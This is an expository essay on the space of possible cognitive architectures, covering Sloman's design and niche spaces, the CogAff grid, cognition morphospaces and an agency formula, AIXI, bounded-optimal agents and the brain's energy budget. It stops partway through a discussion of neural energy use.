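# The space of possible cognitive architectures and the constraints that narrow it

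## What is a cognitive architecture, and what is meant by a space of them?

A cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of a mind: its parts, what each part does, and how the parts pass information and control to one another. Psychologists use the term for the human mind, and AI researchers use it for the frameworks on which they build intelligent programs. The "space" of cognitive architectures is the range of such organisations, including those of animals, machines, and creatures that never evolved. The main question is which of them could exist and what rules out the rest.

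The term came from computing. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) begins with a digital computer, which has a processor, a memory and links between them, and which repeatedly fetches an instruction and carries it out. The same machine can keep an inventory or play a game because its program can be changed. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, applied this division to people. On his account, the architecture of the mind is the fixed structure within which thinking takes place, while what a person knows or wants can change.

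### Architecture, mechanism and knowledge

Two robot vacuum cleaners can be made from the same parts and still have different architectures, because the parts can have different jobs and connections. Suppose robots A and B each have a bumper switch, a processor, a memory chip and two motorised wheels. In robot A, the bumper switch feeds a routine that reverses the wheels and turns the robot a little, and the memory chip holds only the cleaning timetable. In robot B, the bumper switch feeds the memory chip, which holds a map of every obstacle found so far. A routine reads the map, compares several routes across the floor and sends the best one to the wheels.

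B's knowledge is what its map contains. If someone carries B from the kitchen to the bedroom, the map soon changes, but the architecture stays the same. A mechanism is how a part does its work. An engineer could replace B's hand-written route-finder with a trained neural network that takes in the same map and produces the same sort of route. This would change the mechanism without changing the architecture.

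The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, separates architecture from mechanism in the same way. He describes reactive systems, which respond as soon as a triggering condition holds, and notes that they can be built from neural networks, condition-action rules, procedure calls or a hard-wired circuit. One mechanism can also serve different architectures. Soar and ACT-R, two long-lived programs for modelling human thought, both use if-then rules, but *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) treats them as distinct because they choose and learn their rules differently.

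The word "architecture" can cause confusion because people also use it for the design of a chip or a single algorithm. Sloman uses it more as one would for a building or a large organisation, to mean the division of the whole into parts with functions. Some researchers use it for a theory of the mind rather than for the mind's own structure. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) reproduces a definition of this kind from the Institute for Creative Technologies, which calls an architecture a hypothesis about the fixed structures that provide a mind. People call Soar, a piece of software, a cognitive architecture in this sense.

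Newell and colleagues say that a person's behaviour depends on their goal, the task environment and their knowledge, as well as on their cognitive architecture. If the architecture were perfect, they add, anyone who knew the other three could predict what the person would do without considering the architecture at all. Its effects become visible where such predictions fail, in slow responses, memory errors, slips of the tongue and perceptual illusions. They suggest that much of psychology is the study of those failures. Architectures are hard to identify from outside because behaviour mostly reflects what a system has learned and only sometimes reveals the underlying organisation.

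### How fixed is "fixed"?

Newell's word "fixed" has given trouble. Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, who built Soar with Newell and John Laird, returned to the definition three decades later and found it too narrow in one respect. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell defined an architecture as a symbol system, which is a form of universal computer. That leaves out buildings, and it leaves out many special-purpose computing devices as well. Robot A would presumably have no architecture at all. Rosenbloom's replacement is a "fixed framework that enables and delimits a space of variations", and he adds a rough equation:

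system = architecture + variations

The parts that vary are the furniture in a house, the programs and data in a computer, and the skills and knowledge in a mind.

According to Rosenbloom, what counts as fixed depends on the period of time under study. Relative to the computer, a program is something that varies. But if the program stays the same while its data change, it is an architecture for the data. Architectures can therefore be layered. In Rosenbloom's own system, Sigma, a graphical architecture implements a cognitive architecture, and some features that other theorists count as basic, such as a particular form of memory for facts, appear only in a third layer made of knowledge and skills.

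Human development makes the word "architecture" even harder to apply. Sloman denies that an intelligent agent must have a fixed architecture. Children acquire large new groups of abilities and new links between old ones, and some people seem to go on extending their architectures for longer than others. He thinks this capacity for self-modification may be a main source of the human mind's power. On Rosenbloom's terms, an architecture that rebuilds itself can still count as one. During the half second it takes someone to catch a ball, only the contents of the organisation change. Over twenty years of growing up, much of the organisation changes too, and the lasting part is whatever drives and limits the growth. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a child has learned something or has changed architecture. This seems acceptable as long as they say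 which period of time they mean.

Recent agent software raises the same issue on a scale of minutes. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model, with separate modules for activities such as planning and reflecting. A regular "heartbeat" activates the modules, and the system can add, remove or swap them according to how well they perform. Here the heartbeat and the rules for swapping are the architecture, and the modules are its changeable contents. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) defines an architecture as a set of constraints on which components are admissible and how they may connect, leaving the algorithms, models and learning procedures open. By that definition, exchanging one admissible module for another does not change the architecture.

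A harder question is whether every mind has parts in the required sense. Sloman mentions robot controllers, evolved with genetic algorithms, that sometimes worked although nobody could understand them. Some sets of requirements may be so entangled that no system with cleanly separated functions can meet them. He leaves the question open, but allows that a tangled system may still have a higher-level order that researchers lack the concepts to describe. If so, researchers would have to discover its architecture by experiment, because no blueprint exists.

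### Sloman's proposal

Sloman's 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, gave the subject its name. It proposed surveying the designs that behaving systems can have, and the abilities that come with each, instead of asking whether a given thing has a mind. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in such a survey the minds that arose on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every kind of AI that anyone might build. Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, similarly argues against using the human mind as the standard for measuring all others.

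Sloman thought the space of possible architectures contains many discontinuities. He rejected both a single line dividing things with minds from things without them and a continuum that rises by small degrees from the thermostat to the human being. Both views assume a single property that things either have or lack, or have to different degrees.

Sloman's 1996 paper gives examples of jumps between designs. Processing speed can increase gradually, but a system can't gradually acquire a notation that allows unlimited nesting. Suppose a system can represent "Anna thinks that Ben is lying" and, by a separate provision, "Carl thinks that Anna thinks that Ben is lying". Its designer can keep adding provisions for deeper levels, but there will always be a limit. A single rule that lets any sentence contain another sentence removes that limit at once. Sloman counts the move from a purely reactive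 design to one that can represent and compare possible actions as another jump. An animal may have made one jump and not another, so no single jump can separate things that have minds from things that don't.

The argument rests largely on an analogy with software, where such breaks are obvious to programmers. It is less clear that they must show in behaviour. A trained network might handle nesting two levels deep reliably, three levels fairly well and five levels badly, so that its ability appears to decline gradually. Sloman's claim is about designs, and a design can contain a break even when performance changes smoothly.

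Self-awareness is the clearest example of what a survey of designs can offer in place of a verdict. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman notes that ordinary intuitions about consciousness conflict: a sleepwalker who opens a door must have seen the handle, and seeing requires being conscious, yet the sleepwalker is asleep. He therefore asks what designs different kinds of self-awareness require. If introspection only means using information about one's own state, nearly every program introspects, including one that checks whether two stored values match. A more demanding kind needs subsystems that observe the rest of the system while it runs, summarise what they find in high-level terms such as "no nearer to a solution than before", and keep the summaries for later use. An engineer could try to meet these requirements, and an animal or a machine may meet some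 and not others.

"Space" is still partly a metaphor, because there is no agreed set of coordinates for placing architectures in it. Newell and colleagues found it extremely difficult to compare architectures because each divides up the subject in its own way. Two decades later, Sloman complained that the field still lacked good concepts for describing designs and requirements. His idea of trajectories, the routes by which one design can turn into another, gives the metaphor some content. Roughly, two designs are near each other when a few feasible changes can turn one into the other.

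### Designs and niches

Given enough time and memory, any programmable computer can compute what any other can. Newell and colleagues ask why the choice of architecture would then matter, and answer with ten requirements that go beyond universal computation. A human mind has to act in real time, in an environment full of changing detail, with a body that has many degrees of freedom. It also has to learn continuously, acquire abilities through development, use language and live in a community. Universality doesn't guarantee speed, so a universal design could still take too long to respond to a falling branch.

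Sloman calls such a set of requirements a niche. A niche includes the environment, the tasks and the available resources. It need not be natural, since a job specification for a robot also describes one. Design space contains the possible architectures, and niche space contains the possible sets of requirements. The mapping between them shows which designs meet which requirements, and how well. The requirements for winning Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, occupy a tiny region of niche space. Sloman points out that a machine could win the game convincingly and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

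The mapping is seldom one to one. Robots A and B clean the same floor. A needs almost no memory and works just as well after someone moves the sofa, but it crosses some patches many times. B finishes in fewer passes, but it needs more computation and makes errors whenever its map is out of date. One design dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Neither robot dominates the other, so choosing between them requires weighting speed against computation and robustness, and the niche may not determine those weights.

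Sloman supports this conclusion by citing the diversity of life, though the argument from trade-offs does not depend on that evidence. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because species that live side by side often eat different food or are active at different times, and so may occupy different niches.

Niches also change as organisms evolve, because every organism is part of the environment of others. A change in a predator's design, for example, changes the requirements on its prey.

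### Four senses of "possible"

A constraint is anything that makes some designs impossible, unworkable in a niche, or out of reach. The meaning of "possible mind" depends on which of these limits is being considered.

The loosest sense is *describable*, meaning that someone could specify the design without contradiction. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and proves that the set of them is infinite. This is unsurprising given that premise, since programs can be arbitrarily long. But if every difference in software makes a different mind, robot B becomes a new mind each time it adds a chair to its map. We can therefore infer very little from the result about how many architectures there are, and nothing about which of them anyone will encounter.

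Physical law makes some architectures impossible to build, even though they are easy to describe. For example, a robot with 300 on-off sensors could be controlled by a table that lists the right response to every combination of readings. But the table would need 2<sup>300</sup> rows, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, while the observable universe contains something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Sloman suggests that a software equivalent of an adult human brain might be feasible in theory but not in practice, if it had to stay within human-like limits of weight, size, speed and energy.

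A design that can be built is *workable* only if it meets the requirements of its niche. A robot that deliberates for ten minutes before each movement is physically possible, and it could play chess by post but not cross a busy road. Physical limits are the same in every niche, but workability depends on the niche, so anyone who claims that a design is workable needs to specify which niche they mean.

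A design may suit its niche perfectly and still not be *reachable* from what exists now. Evolution can reach a design only if every intermediate form survives and reproduces, and training can reach one only if small adjustments to a network lead there under the data and error measure in use. Engineers can jump to designs that neither process could reach step by step, but only to ones they can think of, pay for and get to run. Sloman takes the space of artificial designs to be larger than the biological one, because it is less constrained.

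Which designs can be reached depends on the starting point as well as the method. Sloman suspects that no treatment of a frog's egg could turn it into a giraffe, but he does not rule out that many generations of selection could lead from frogs to giraffes, perhaps through a simpler form like their common ancestor. Similarly, he suggests that it may be physically impossible to assemble a working adult human brain piece by piece, because its three-dimensional structure is too intricate, but possible to grow one in a laboratory.

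## How can the space be mapped, and what do its empty regions mean?

Anyone who wants to map the possible architectures first has to decide which differences between them matter. Sloman chose the functions of a mind's parts. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, divides an agent in two ways at once. Three columns separate perception, central processing and action. Three rows separate reactive processes from deliberative ones, which compare possible actions or futures before a choice, and from meta-management, which monitors, evaluates and redirects the agent's own thinking. Together the rows and columns make a grid of nine boxes, the CogAff scheme (from "cognition and affect"). A car driver uses all nine:

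| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-management** | Seeing that another driver is confused | Noticing that one's mind has wandered and bringing it back | Waving an apology |
| **Deliberative** | Seeing a gap as big enough to park in | Comparing two routes home | Parking in several planned steps |
| **Reactive** | Detecting a sudden movement | Selecting between braking and swerving | Pressing the brake |

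Two of the examples in the top row concern other people's minds. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, suggests why they belong there: the machinery that lets an agent represent its own past thoughts without acting on them could also represent others' thoughts.

### Placing agents in the grid

An insect-like agent fills only the bottom row, as does robot A, the vacuum cleaner that reverses whenever it bumps into something. Such an agent can still settle conflicts between responses. If a threat triggers both fighting and fleeing, the more strongly activated response can suppress the other. Sloman calls this arrangement "proto-deliberative" and thinks it is probably common in insects. He counts it as reactive because the agent never represents what would happen if it fled.

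Suppose that a rat can represent two routes to some food, one of them past a sleeping cat, and compare them before it moves. It would then fill the bottom two rows, as robot B does with its map and route-finder. Sloman suggests that rats may lack meta-management, and therefore some kinds of self-awareness and self-control. An adult human fills all three rows, because a person can compare the routes, notice ten minutes later that they are still comparing, and decide to stop.

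These placements are tentative, because behaviour alone can't settle them. Sloman (2004) points out in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that a reactive system with enough evolution or training behind it can do much of what a deliberative one does, though it needs far more storage for special cases. To find out which kind of system a rat is, researchers would have to test it on cases it could not have stored, or examine its brain.

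Sloman's proposal for the human case, H-CogAff, fills every box and adds features the grid doesn't show. A fast alarm system receives signals from all parts of the architecture and can redirect all of them, for example by making a person freeze. It has to match patterns because reasoning would take too long, so it sometimes raises false alarms. Perception and action have many levels, each linked to the central processes, whereas many other designs have one narrow input and one narrow output. Meta-management can switch between "personae", so a person manages their thinking differently in the office and at home. H-CogAff was still a sketch in 2010, when Sloman reported that only parts of it had working implementations.

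If each of the nine boxes can be filled or empty, there are 512 patterns. We can explain why some of these patterns have no instances. According to Sloman, deliberative mechanisms have to run on reactive ones, much as a chess program has to run on circuits that respond to their inputs. That excludes any pattern with deliberative mechanisms but no reactive ones. An agent that monitors all of its own processes is also impossible, because it would have to monitor the monitoring, and so on without end.

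The grid also leaves out much. Sloman says that a description of an architecture should specify the types of component, the connections between them, the forms of representation they use, and their functions. Two agents could fill the same boxes in the grid and differ in everything else. Sloman calls the scheme a "crude first-draft division" and hopes for something like the periodic table, though much more complicated, from which researchers could derive the mental states that each design makes possible.

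Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student in Sloman's group, built software to protect a computer from intruders, and its design fits the grid badly. Several monitors watched the same system and one another. When a monitor found an anomaly, it could restore the original code of the damaged part, so an intruder had to disable all the monitors at once to escape detection. In the grid this looks like ordinary meta-management, because the grid doesn't show how many managers there are or whether any of them is in charge. Sloman doesn't claim that such an arrangement occurs in nature.

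### Did evolution add the layers one by one?

The rows closely resemble a discredited theory of the brain. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean began to develop the idea of a "triune brain", in which evolution added an emotional layer around a reptilian core, then a rational layer around both. Joseph Cesario and colleagues argued against this theory in a 2020 paper, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, which each lineage has modified in its own way, so the mammalian brain is not a finished reptile brain with a cortex added on top.

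The neuroscientist Paul Cisek offers an alternative history in *Resynthesizing Behavior Through Phylogenetic Refinement* (2019). He begins with simple feedback loops that early animals used to control their relation to the world, such as the loop that kept them near food. On his account, evolution then divided these loops into more specialised ones. New abilities came largely from changes to old circuits, so we would not expect to find an untouched ancient layer underneath.

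A defender of the grid can answer that it classifies functions regardless of the order in which they appeared. Sloman comes close to this answer when he says that an analysis of designs need not follow the order in which they evolved. He also gives an engineering reason for layers that doesn't depend on history. A single controller for every circumstance would be enormously complicated, and it is often simpler to build several modules for different situations and add another that switches between them as the context changes.

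But Sloman himself had labelled the rows "oldest", "older" and "newest" in 2002, and said they evolved at different times. Those labels are a historical claim, so the functional answer doesn't justify them. It would be better to drop them, along with the expectation that reactive processes are much the same in every species. If evolution refined whole circuits, human reactive processes have probably changed to suit the planning that now depends on them.

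The defence is weaker for the columns. Cisek doubts that perception, cognition and action are separate stages. A fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to keep rising at a steady rate. What the fielder sees and how they run determine each other, so it is hard to say which column the process belongs in. Sloman partly meets this objection by rejecting a cycle in which the agent perceives, then thinks, then acts, and having all the boxes work at the same time. He also treats the boxes as parts of a virtual machine, an organisation of processes like that of a running program, whose parts need not match separate pieces of hardware. But the grid still depends on telling the functions apart, which may not be possible in the fielder's case.

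Some schemes give up this protection by naming brain regions. The lecture slides *Affect and Protoaffect* summarise one by Andrew Ortony, Donald Norman and William Revelle, who link a reactive level mostly to the basal ganglia, limbic system and brain stem, a routine level to areas including the cerebellum and sensorimotor cortex, and a reflective level mainly to the prefrontal cortex. Anatomical evidence bears directly on such a scheme. The basal ganglia appear in both the reactive and the routine levels, which suggests that the levels are not anatomically separate.

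### Human-likeness and consciousness

In his 2016 essay *Conscious Exotica*, Murray Shanahan mapped beings by how human-like they are and by their capacity for consciousness, rather than by the parts of their minds. A brick belongs at the bottom of both axes and a human near the top of both, with other animals roughly between them. He was most interested in a region with no known occupants, which would contain beings with a great capacity for consciousness and very little resemblance to us. He called them conscious exotica.

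This region may look empty only because we could not recognise anything in it. People attribute consciousness to other creatures largely because of behaviour they can interpret, and behaviour gets harder to interpret as creatures become less human-like. Shanahan later argued that aspects of consciousness which occur together in humans might occur separately in a machine, which could be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. Such a machine would have no single position on the map's vertical axis.

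### Three spaces of cognition

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent attempt to map real systems. They borrow the morphospace, a plot in which biologists arrange organisms by a few features of form to see which combinations occur. They hope this will avoid the dispute about what counts as cognition. They treat cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and they place very different systems side by side. But the dispute partly returns when someone has to choose which features to plot.

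Their first space covers living things without neurons and some engineered relatives. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development in producing the system. It contains bacteria, single-celled animals, slime moulds, the immune system and xenobots, which are small mobile constructs built from animal cells. A nematode worm with a simple nervous system helps mark the boundary.

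Many of the hybrids in this space consist of a living system in surroundings that people have designed. The slime mould *Physarum* spreads irregularly when nothing confines it, but in a maze with food it settles into short routes. Solé and colleagues describe the process as the minimisation of a transport cost. For each tube the cost is

½ × (L / D) × Q<sup>2</sup>

where L is the tube's length, D is how easily it conducts fluid and Q is the flow through it. Suppose two tubes join the same pieces of food and conduct equally well, but one is three times as long. The total cost is lowest when the short tube carries three quarters of the flow. The mould reinforces tubes that carry a lot of flow, which raises their D and draws still more flow into them, until the short route dominates. The mould never represents the maze or compares routes. The solution comes from its growth and the walls together,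 so Solé and colleagues count the combination as a hybrid.

The second space contains animals with nervous systems, artificial agents and groups of either. Its axes are individual agency, the complexity of interactions between agents, and computational complexity. Ant-like societies combine simple individuals with dense interaction. Honeybee colonies lie further along the agency axis because individual bees learn and remember more, and humans lie further still. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap in agency between them and animals. The hybrids include robots controlled by cultured neurons, and groups of insects that accept robots as members. A minority of robots can shift such a group's decision.

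The third space is for pairings of a person with an AI system. In the text, Solé and colleagues give its axes as the AI's cognitive complexity, the degree of human feedback control, and the depth of exchange between person and AI. The caption of their diagram replaces feedback control with human cognitive complexity. One of their main examples is the "humanbot", a person so closely attached to a chatbot that the two reinforce each other's errors. Weak human control distinguishes this pairing from a healthy one, and Solé and colleagues say explicitly that it does not require low human ability. On the caption's axes, then, a humanbot and a well-regulated partnership could occupy the same point.

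None of the three spaces has a metric, so the map can show that a honeybee has more agency than an ant but not how much more. This also means that a gap has no definite width. Suppose three systems have agency scores of 1, 2 and 9. If only their order matters, the scores could equally be 1, 2 and 3, and the gap would disappear. An empty corner is more robust. If no artificial system combines high computational complexity with as much agency as a mammal, that remains true however the axes are stretched. The agency gap is best understood as an empty corner of this kind.

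### Is the agency gap a finding?

Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with the environment so as to maintain itself as an organised entity. They also propose a formula for it. Let V(x, E) be the viability of a system in state x and environment E, meaning its distance from a point of no return such as starvation or structural collapse. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected viability that the system accumulates over a period T is

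J(π) = expected value of ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> V(x(t), E(t)) dt

Agency is then the sensitivity of J to the policy:

agency = |∂J / ∂π|

A cell with one decision to make shows how this works. It feeds with probability p. If it feeds, its viability is V<sub>1</sub>, and if it doesn't, its viability is V<sub>2</sub>. So

J = pV<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p)V<sub>2</sub>

and the rate at which J changes with p is V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>. The cell's agency is |V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>|. If feeding leaves it with reserves for ten hours and not feeding leaves it with reserves for two, its agency is 8.

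A program that can print either of two answers still has its files on the disk, and its owner can still restart it, whichever answer it prints. V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are therefore equal, so the program's agency is zero. This holds whether it adds two numbers or proves a difficult theorem.

The formula measures how much is at stake in the system's choices, not how well it chooses. In the example, a cell that never feeds has an agency of 8, the same as one that always feeds. Agency also depends on circumstances. If a keeper feeds a zoo animal whatever it does, its agency falls, although it has the same architecture as its wild relatives. Conversely, if an operator permanently deleted every copy of a program that gave a wrong answer, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> would differ, and the program would gain agency without any change to its code.

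Comparing the agency of a bacterium and a human requires a common scale of viability. The result may also depend on the time horizon T, since few human choices affect survival within the next second. When a system has more than two possible actions, there are many ways to vary its policy, and the formula does not specify how to combine them into one number.

The choice of V alone can decide the result. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a machine from the early days of cybernetics, rearranged its own connections at random whenever its state left a permitted range. Solé and colleagues present it as an early machine with a form of agency. That is right if V measures how far the machine is from the edge of its range. If V measures how far it is from destruction, its agency is close to zero, because failing to stabilise would not destroy it.

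So most programs rank low on agency largely because of how the term is defined and how people run software. Solé and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people can copy, pause, reset and restart artificial systems without loss, and supply their objectives from outside. If the axis instead measured intelligence as Shanahan defines it, the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, some programs would probably rank above some animals.

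One observation here still does not follow from the definition. An organism has to keep replacing its nested parts while remaining the same individual, and no existing machine comes close to doing this. Neither evolution nor engineers have so far combined such self-maintenance with high computational complexity. Whether that absence is evidence about what they could produce depends on why this corner of the space is empty.

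### Reading an empty region

Solé and colleagues attribute the voids in general to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. But they say the voids in the space without neurons represent forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have yet produced, rather than impossible ones. An empty region looks the same on the map whatever its cause, so identifying the cause requires evidence from outside the map.

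Showing that a region is impossible requires an argument that covers every design in it, such as the regress that rules out complete self-monitoring, or a limit from physics. Repeated failure to build something is much weaker evidence. A single working system is enough to prove that such systems can exist, as Sloman remarks about theories of what is possible, but it is difficult to establish that the system is what its builder says it is.

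Other designs may be possible but unstable, existing for a while before they break down or turn into something else. One way to test a design's stability is to build it, disturb it and see whether it recovers. Robots that run on cultured neurons are a plausible case, because the living tissue is fragile and hard to scale up. Partnerships between people and AI systems may be another. According to *Cognition spaces*, a cooperative pairing lasts only while the two sides' goals and behaviours overlap, so one could look for pairings that form often but seldom last.

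A region that nobody has reached yet should fill when the starting point or the search method changes. This happened in the space of human–AI pairings, where the region of complex AI and rich conversation stayed largely empty until large language models arrived. Something similar happens with organoids, small organ-like structures grown from cells. They usually remain shapeless in uniform surroundings, but brain organoids can develop layers like those of the cortex when fluid flows through the culture. The cells were already able to form layers, but the earlier surroundings did not cause them to do so.

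A region may also look empty because of how the map was made. If two axes partly measure the same thing, systems will cluster along a diagonal and leave the other corners empty, even if systems could exist there. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dimensions are not independent. They also warn that researchers favour familiar materials and timescales in the laboratory and tend to look for minds that have neurons and move about. Researchers can check for these problems by redrawing the map with different axes, having people who don't know the hypothesis place the systems, and adding systems that the first map left out. A gap that remains after all these checks is probably not an artefact.

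The most informative experiment on the agency gap would be to build machines that must obtain their own energy and repair their own parts, with no backup copy, and to gradually increase their computational complexity. If the machines keep failing in the same way, researchers can look for the constraint responsible. Energy is an obvious candidate, because a machine that uses energy to maintain itself has less left for computation. If the machines work, this region was empty mainly because people prefer machines that they can switch off, copy and repair.

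## What do limits on energy, time and computation rule out?

Every known mind has limited energy and limited time to act. Imagining an agent without these limits helps show how much of a mind's architecture is due to them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an ideal agent that can do any amount of calculation before each action, even an infinite amount.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that contradict its history so far and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then takes every policy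 p, meaning every possible way of choosing its actions, and works out the total reward V(p, q) that p would collect in environment q up to some horizon. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest value of

Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> × V(p, q)

This agent has almost no architecture. It needs only a record of its history and a way to evaluate the formula. It has no store of general facts, no habits and no subgoals, and it doesn't need meta-management because thinking takes it no time or energy. It learns by using each observation to eliminate some programs, and plans by comparing all policies.

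Nobody can build AIXI, because some of the candidate programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify them all. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, considers only policy programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It follows the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, counting only programs that provably never overestimate. Its computation time per cycle grows as t × 2<sup>l</sup>. A limit of 300 bits, about 37 typed characters, already makes this infeasible, since 2<sup>300</sup> is also the number of rows in the table for a robot with 300 sensors.

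The AIXI ideal leaves out the computation needed to break a code. The RSA cipher, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Hutter points out that AIXI needs very little information to decrypt an RSA message, because the public key already determines the primes. For any real agent, the difficulty is in calculating them.

Some built-in structure would still be necessary even with unlimited computation, because reflexes can make up for missing experience as well as for slow thinking. Hutter imagines two environments in which the first action settles all later rewards. Action 1 leads to permanent reward in one and permanent failure in the other, and action 0 does the reverse. An agent with no prior knowledge can't do well in both, however long it thinks. Similarly, a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat has no chance to learn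 from the mistake. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, as animals need reflexes.

### Memory, shortcuts and division of labour

AIXI takes its whole history into account before every action. If robot B, the vacuum cleaner with a map, did the same and recorded ten sensor readings a second, after a year it would have to go through about 315 million readings before each turn of its wheels. A map with 10,000 squares keeps only what matters for choosing a route. A finite agent can't store everything or reread it in time, so its memory has to select and summarise.

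An agent with limited computation needs shortcuts. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses the Rubik's cube as an example. No position of the cube is more than 20 moves from the solution, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that a machine has to look them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and the whole method fits in a short booklet. An agent with enough computation could plan the whole solution without subgoals.

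When programmers try to approximate AIXI on a real computer, they divide its single formula into parts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a version with an efficient sequence predictor, which serves as a world model, and a planner that samples possible futures to find a good action. Hutter thinks intelligence has a simple definition, but he would give a real system special-purpose methods from the start to reduce the computation.

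### The best program for a given machine

If a finite agent needs several parts, we need a standard for comparing combinations of them. Classical decision theory asks an agent to choose the best action at every instant, which no real agent can do because choosing takes time. A weaker standard lets the agent finish thinking and then judges its answer, but a chess program could meet that standard and take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Asking the agent to choose the best computation for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice needs computation too. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, escape the regress by comparing whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

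l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(Agent(l, M), E), where V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the machine, which runs a program one time step at a time.
- L<sub>M</sub> is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs l. It specifies what the agent does at every moment, given everything it has perceived so far, and that includes doing nothing while it is still computing.
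- E is the environment, and effects(f, E) is the history of states that behaviour f brings about in it.
- U gives each such history a number for how good it is. The designer supplies U, and the agent need not represent it.
- V is the resulting value of the behaviour, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest value.

If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V becomes a probability-weighted average over the possible environments. Russell and Subramanian call M the "architecture", but a cognitive architecture may be partly in the program. Robot B's route-finder, for example, could be entirely software.

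The definition counts thinking time because Agent(l, M) includes it. A program that searches chess to the end of the game would find perfect moves but run out of time and lose. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one, and the definition doesn't give a way to find it.

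Which program works best on a machine can depend on how fast the environment changes. Suppose a machine can run either a reflex, which answers at once and is right 60% of the time, or a planner, which takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward that starts at 1 and shrinks with time. If the reward falls by 0.1 every second, the planner earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, which is less than the reflex's 0.6. If it falls by only 0.02 every second, the planner earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and does better. The two programs do equally well when the reward falls by about 0.067 every second.

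Having both a reflex and a planner can also be best. Suppose the prize keeps its full value until a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A signal announces the deadline. The reflex alone still earns 0.6. The planner alone finishes in time half the time, so it earns 0.45. A program that runs the reflex first, then replaces its answer if the planner finishes in time, earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

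For the simple agents they studied, Russell and Subramanian proved that a single procedure is enough when the deadline is known or when each second of delay lowers the result's value by a fixed amount. Combining a fast procedure with a slow one helps when the agent can't tell how long it has. They tested this in a model of a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly.

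An agent can do well even without knowing how likely the various deadlines are. It can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the latest answer. If the deadline comes after t seconds, the first program designed for at least t seconds has a budget of less than 2t, and all the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t together. A machine four times as fast can therefore finish them by the deadline, so at most a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing the deadline.

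These results cover short, separate tasks, and the designer must already know how good each procedure is. Nobody can do the same calculation for an animal's whole life. Russell and Subramanian say that bounded optimality may be too strict a standard to yield many general results, so they also study programs that would match the best program if they ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

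### What a brain can afford

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The restless brain*. In a resting adult that is roughly 20 watts. A mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so the brain has little room to handle a hard problem by drawing more power.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike lets charged particles through the cell membrane, and the cell then uses ATP, its main energy carrier, to pump them back. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated the energy use of rat cortex with an average of four spikes per neuron per second. According to *Synapses*, they attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons, 13% to maintaining cells at rest, and 6% to recycling chemical signals and processes involving calcium.

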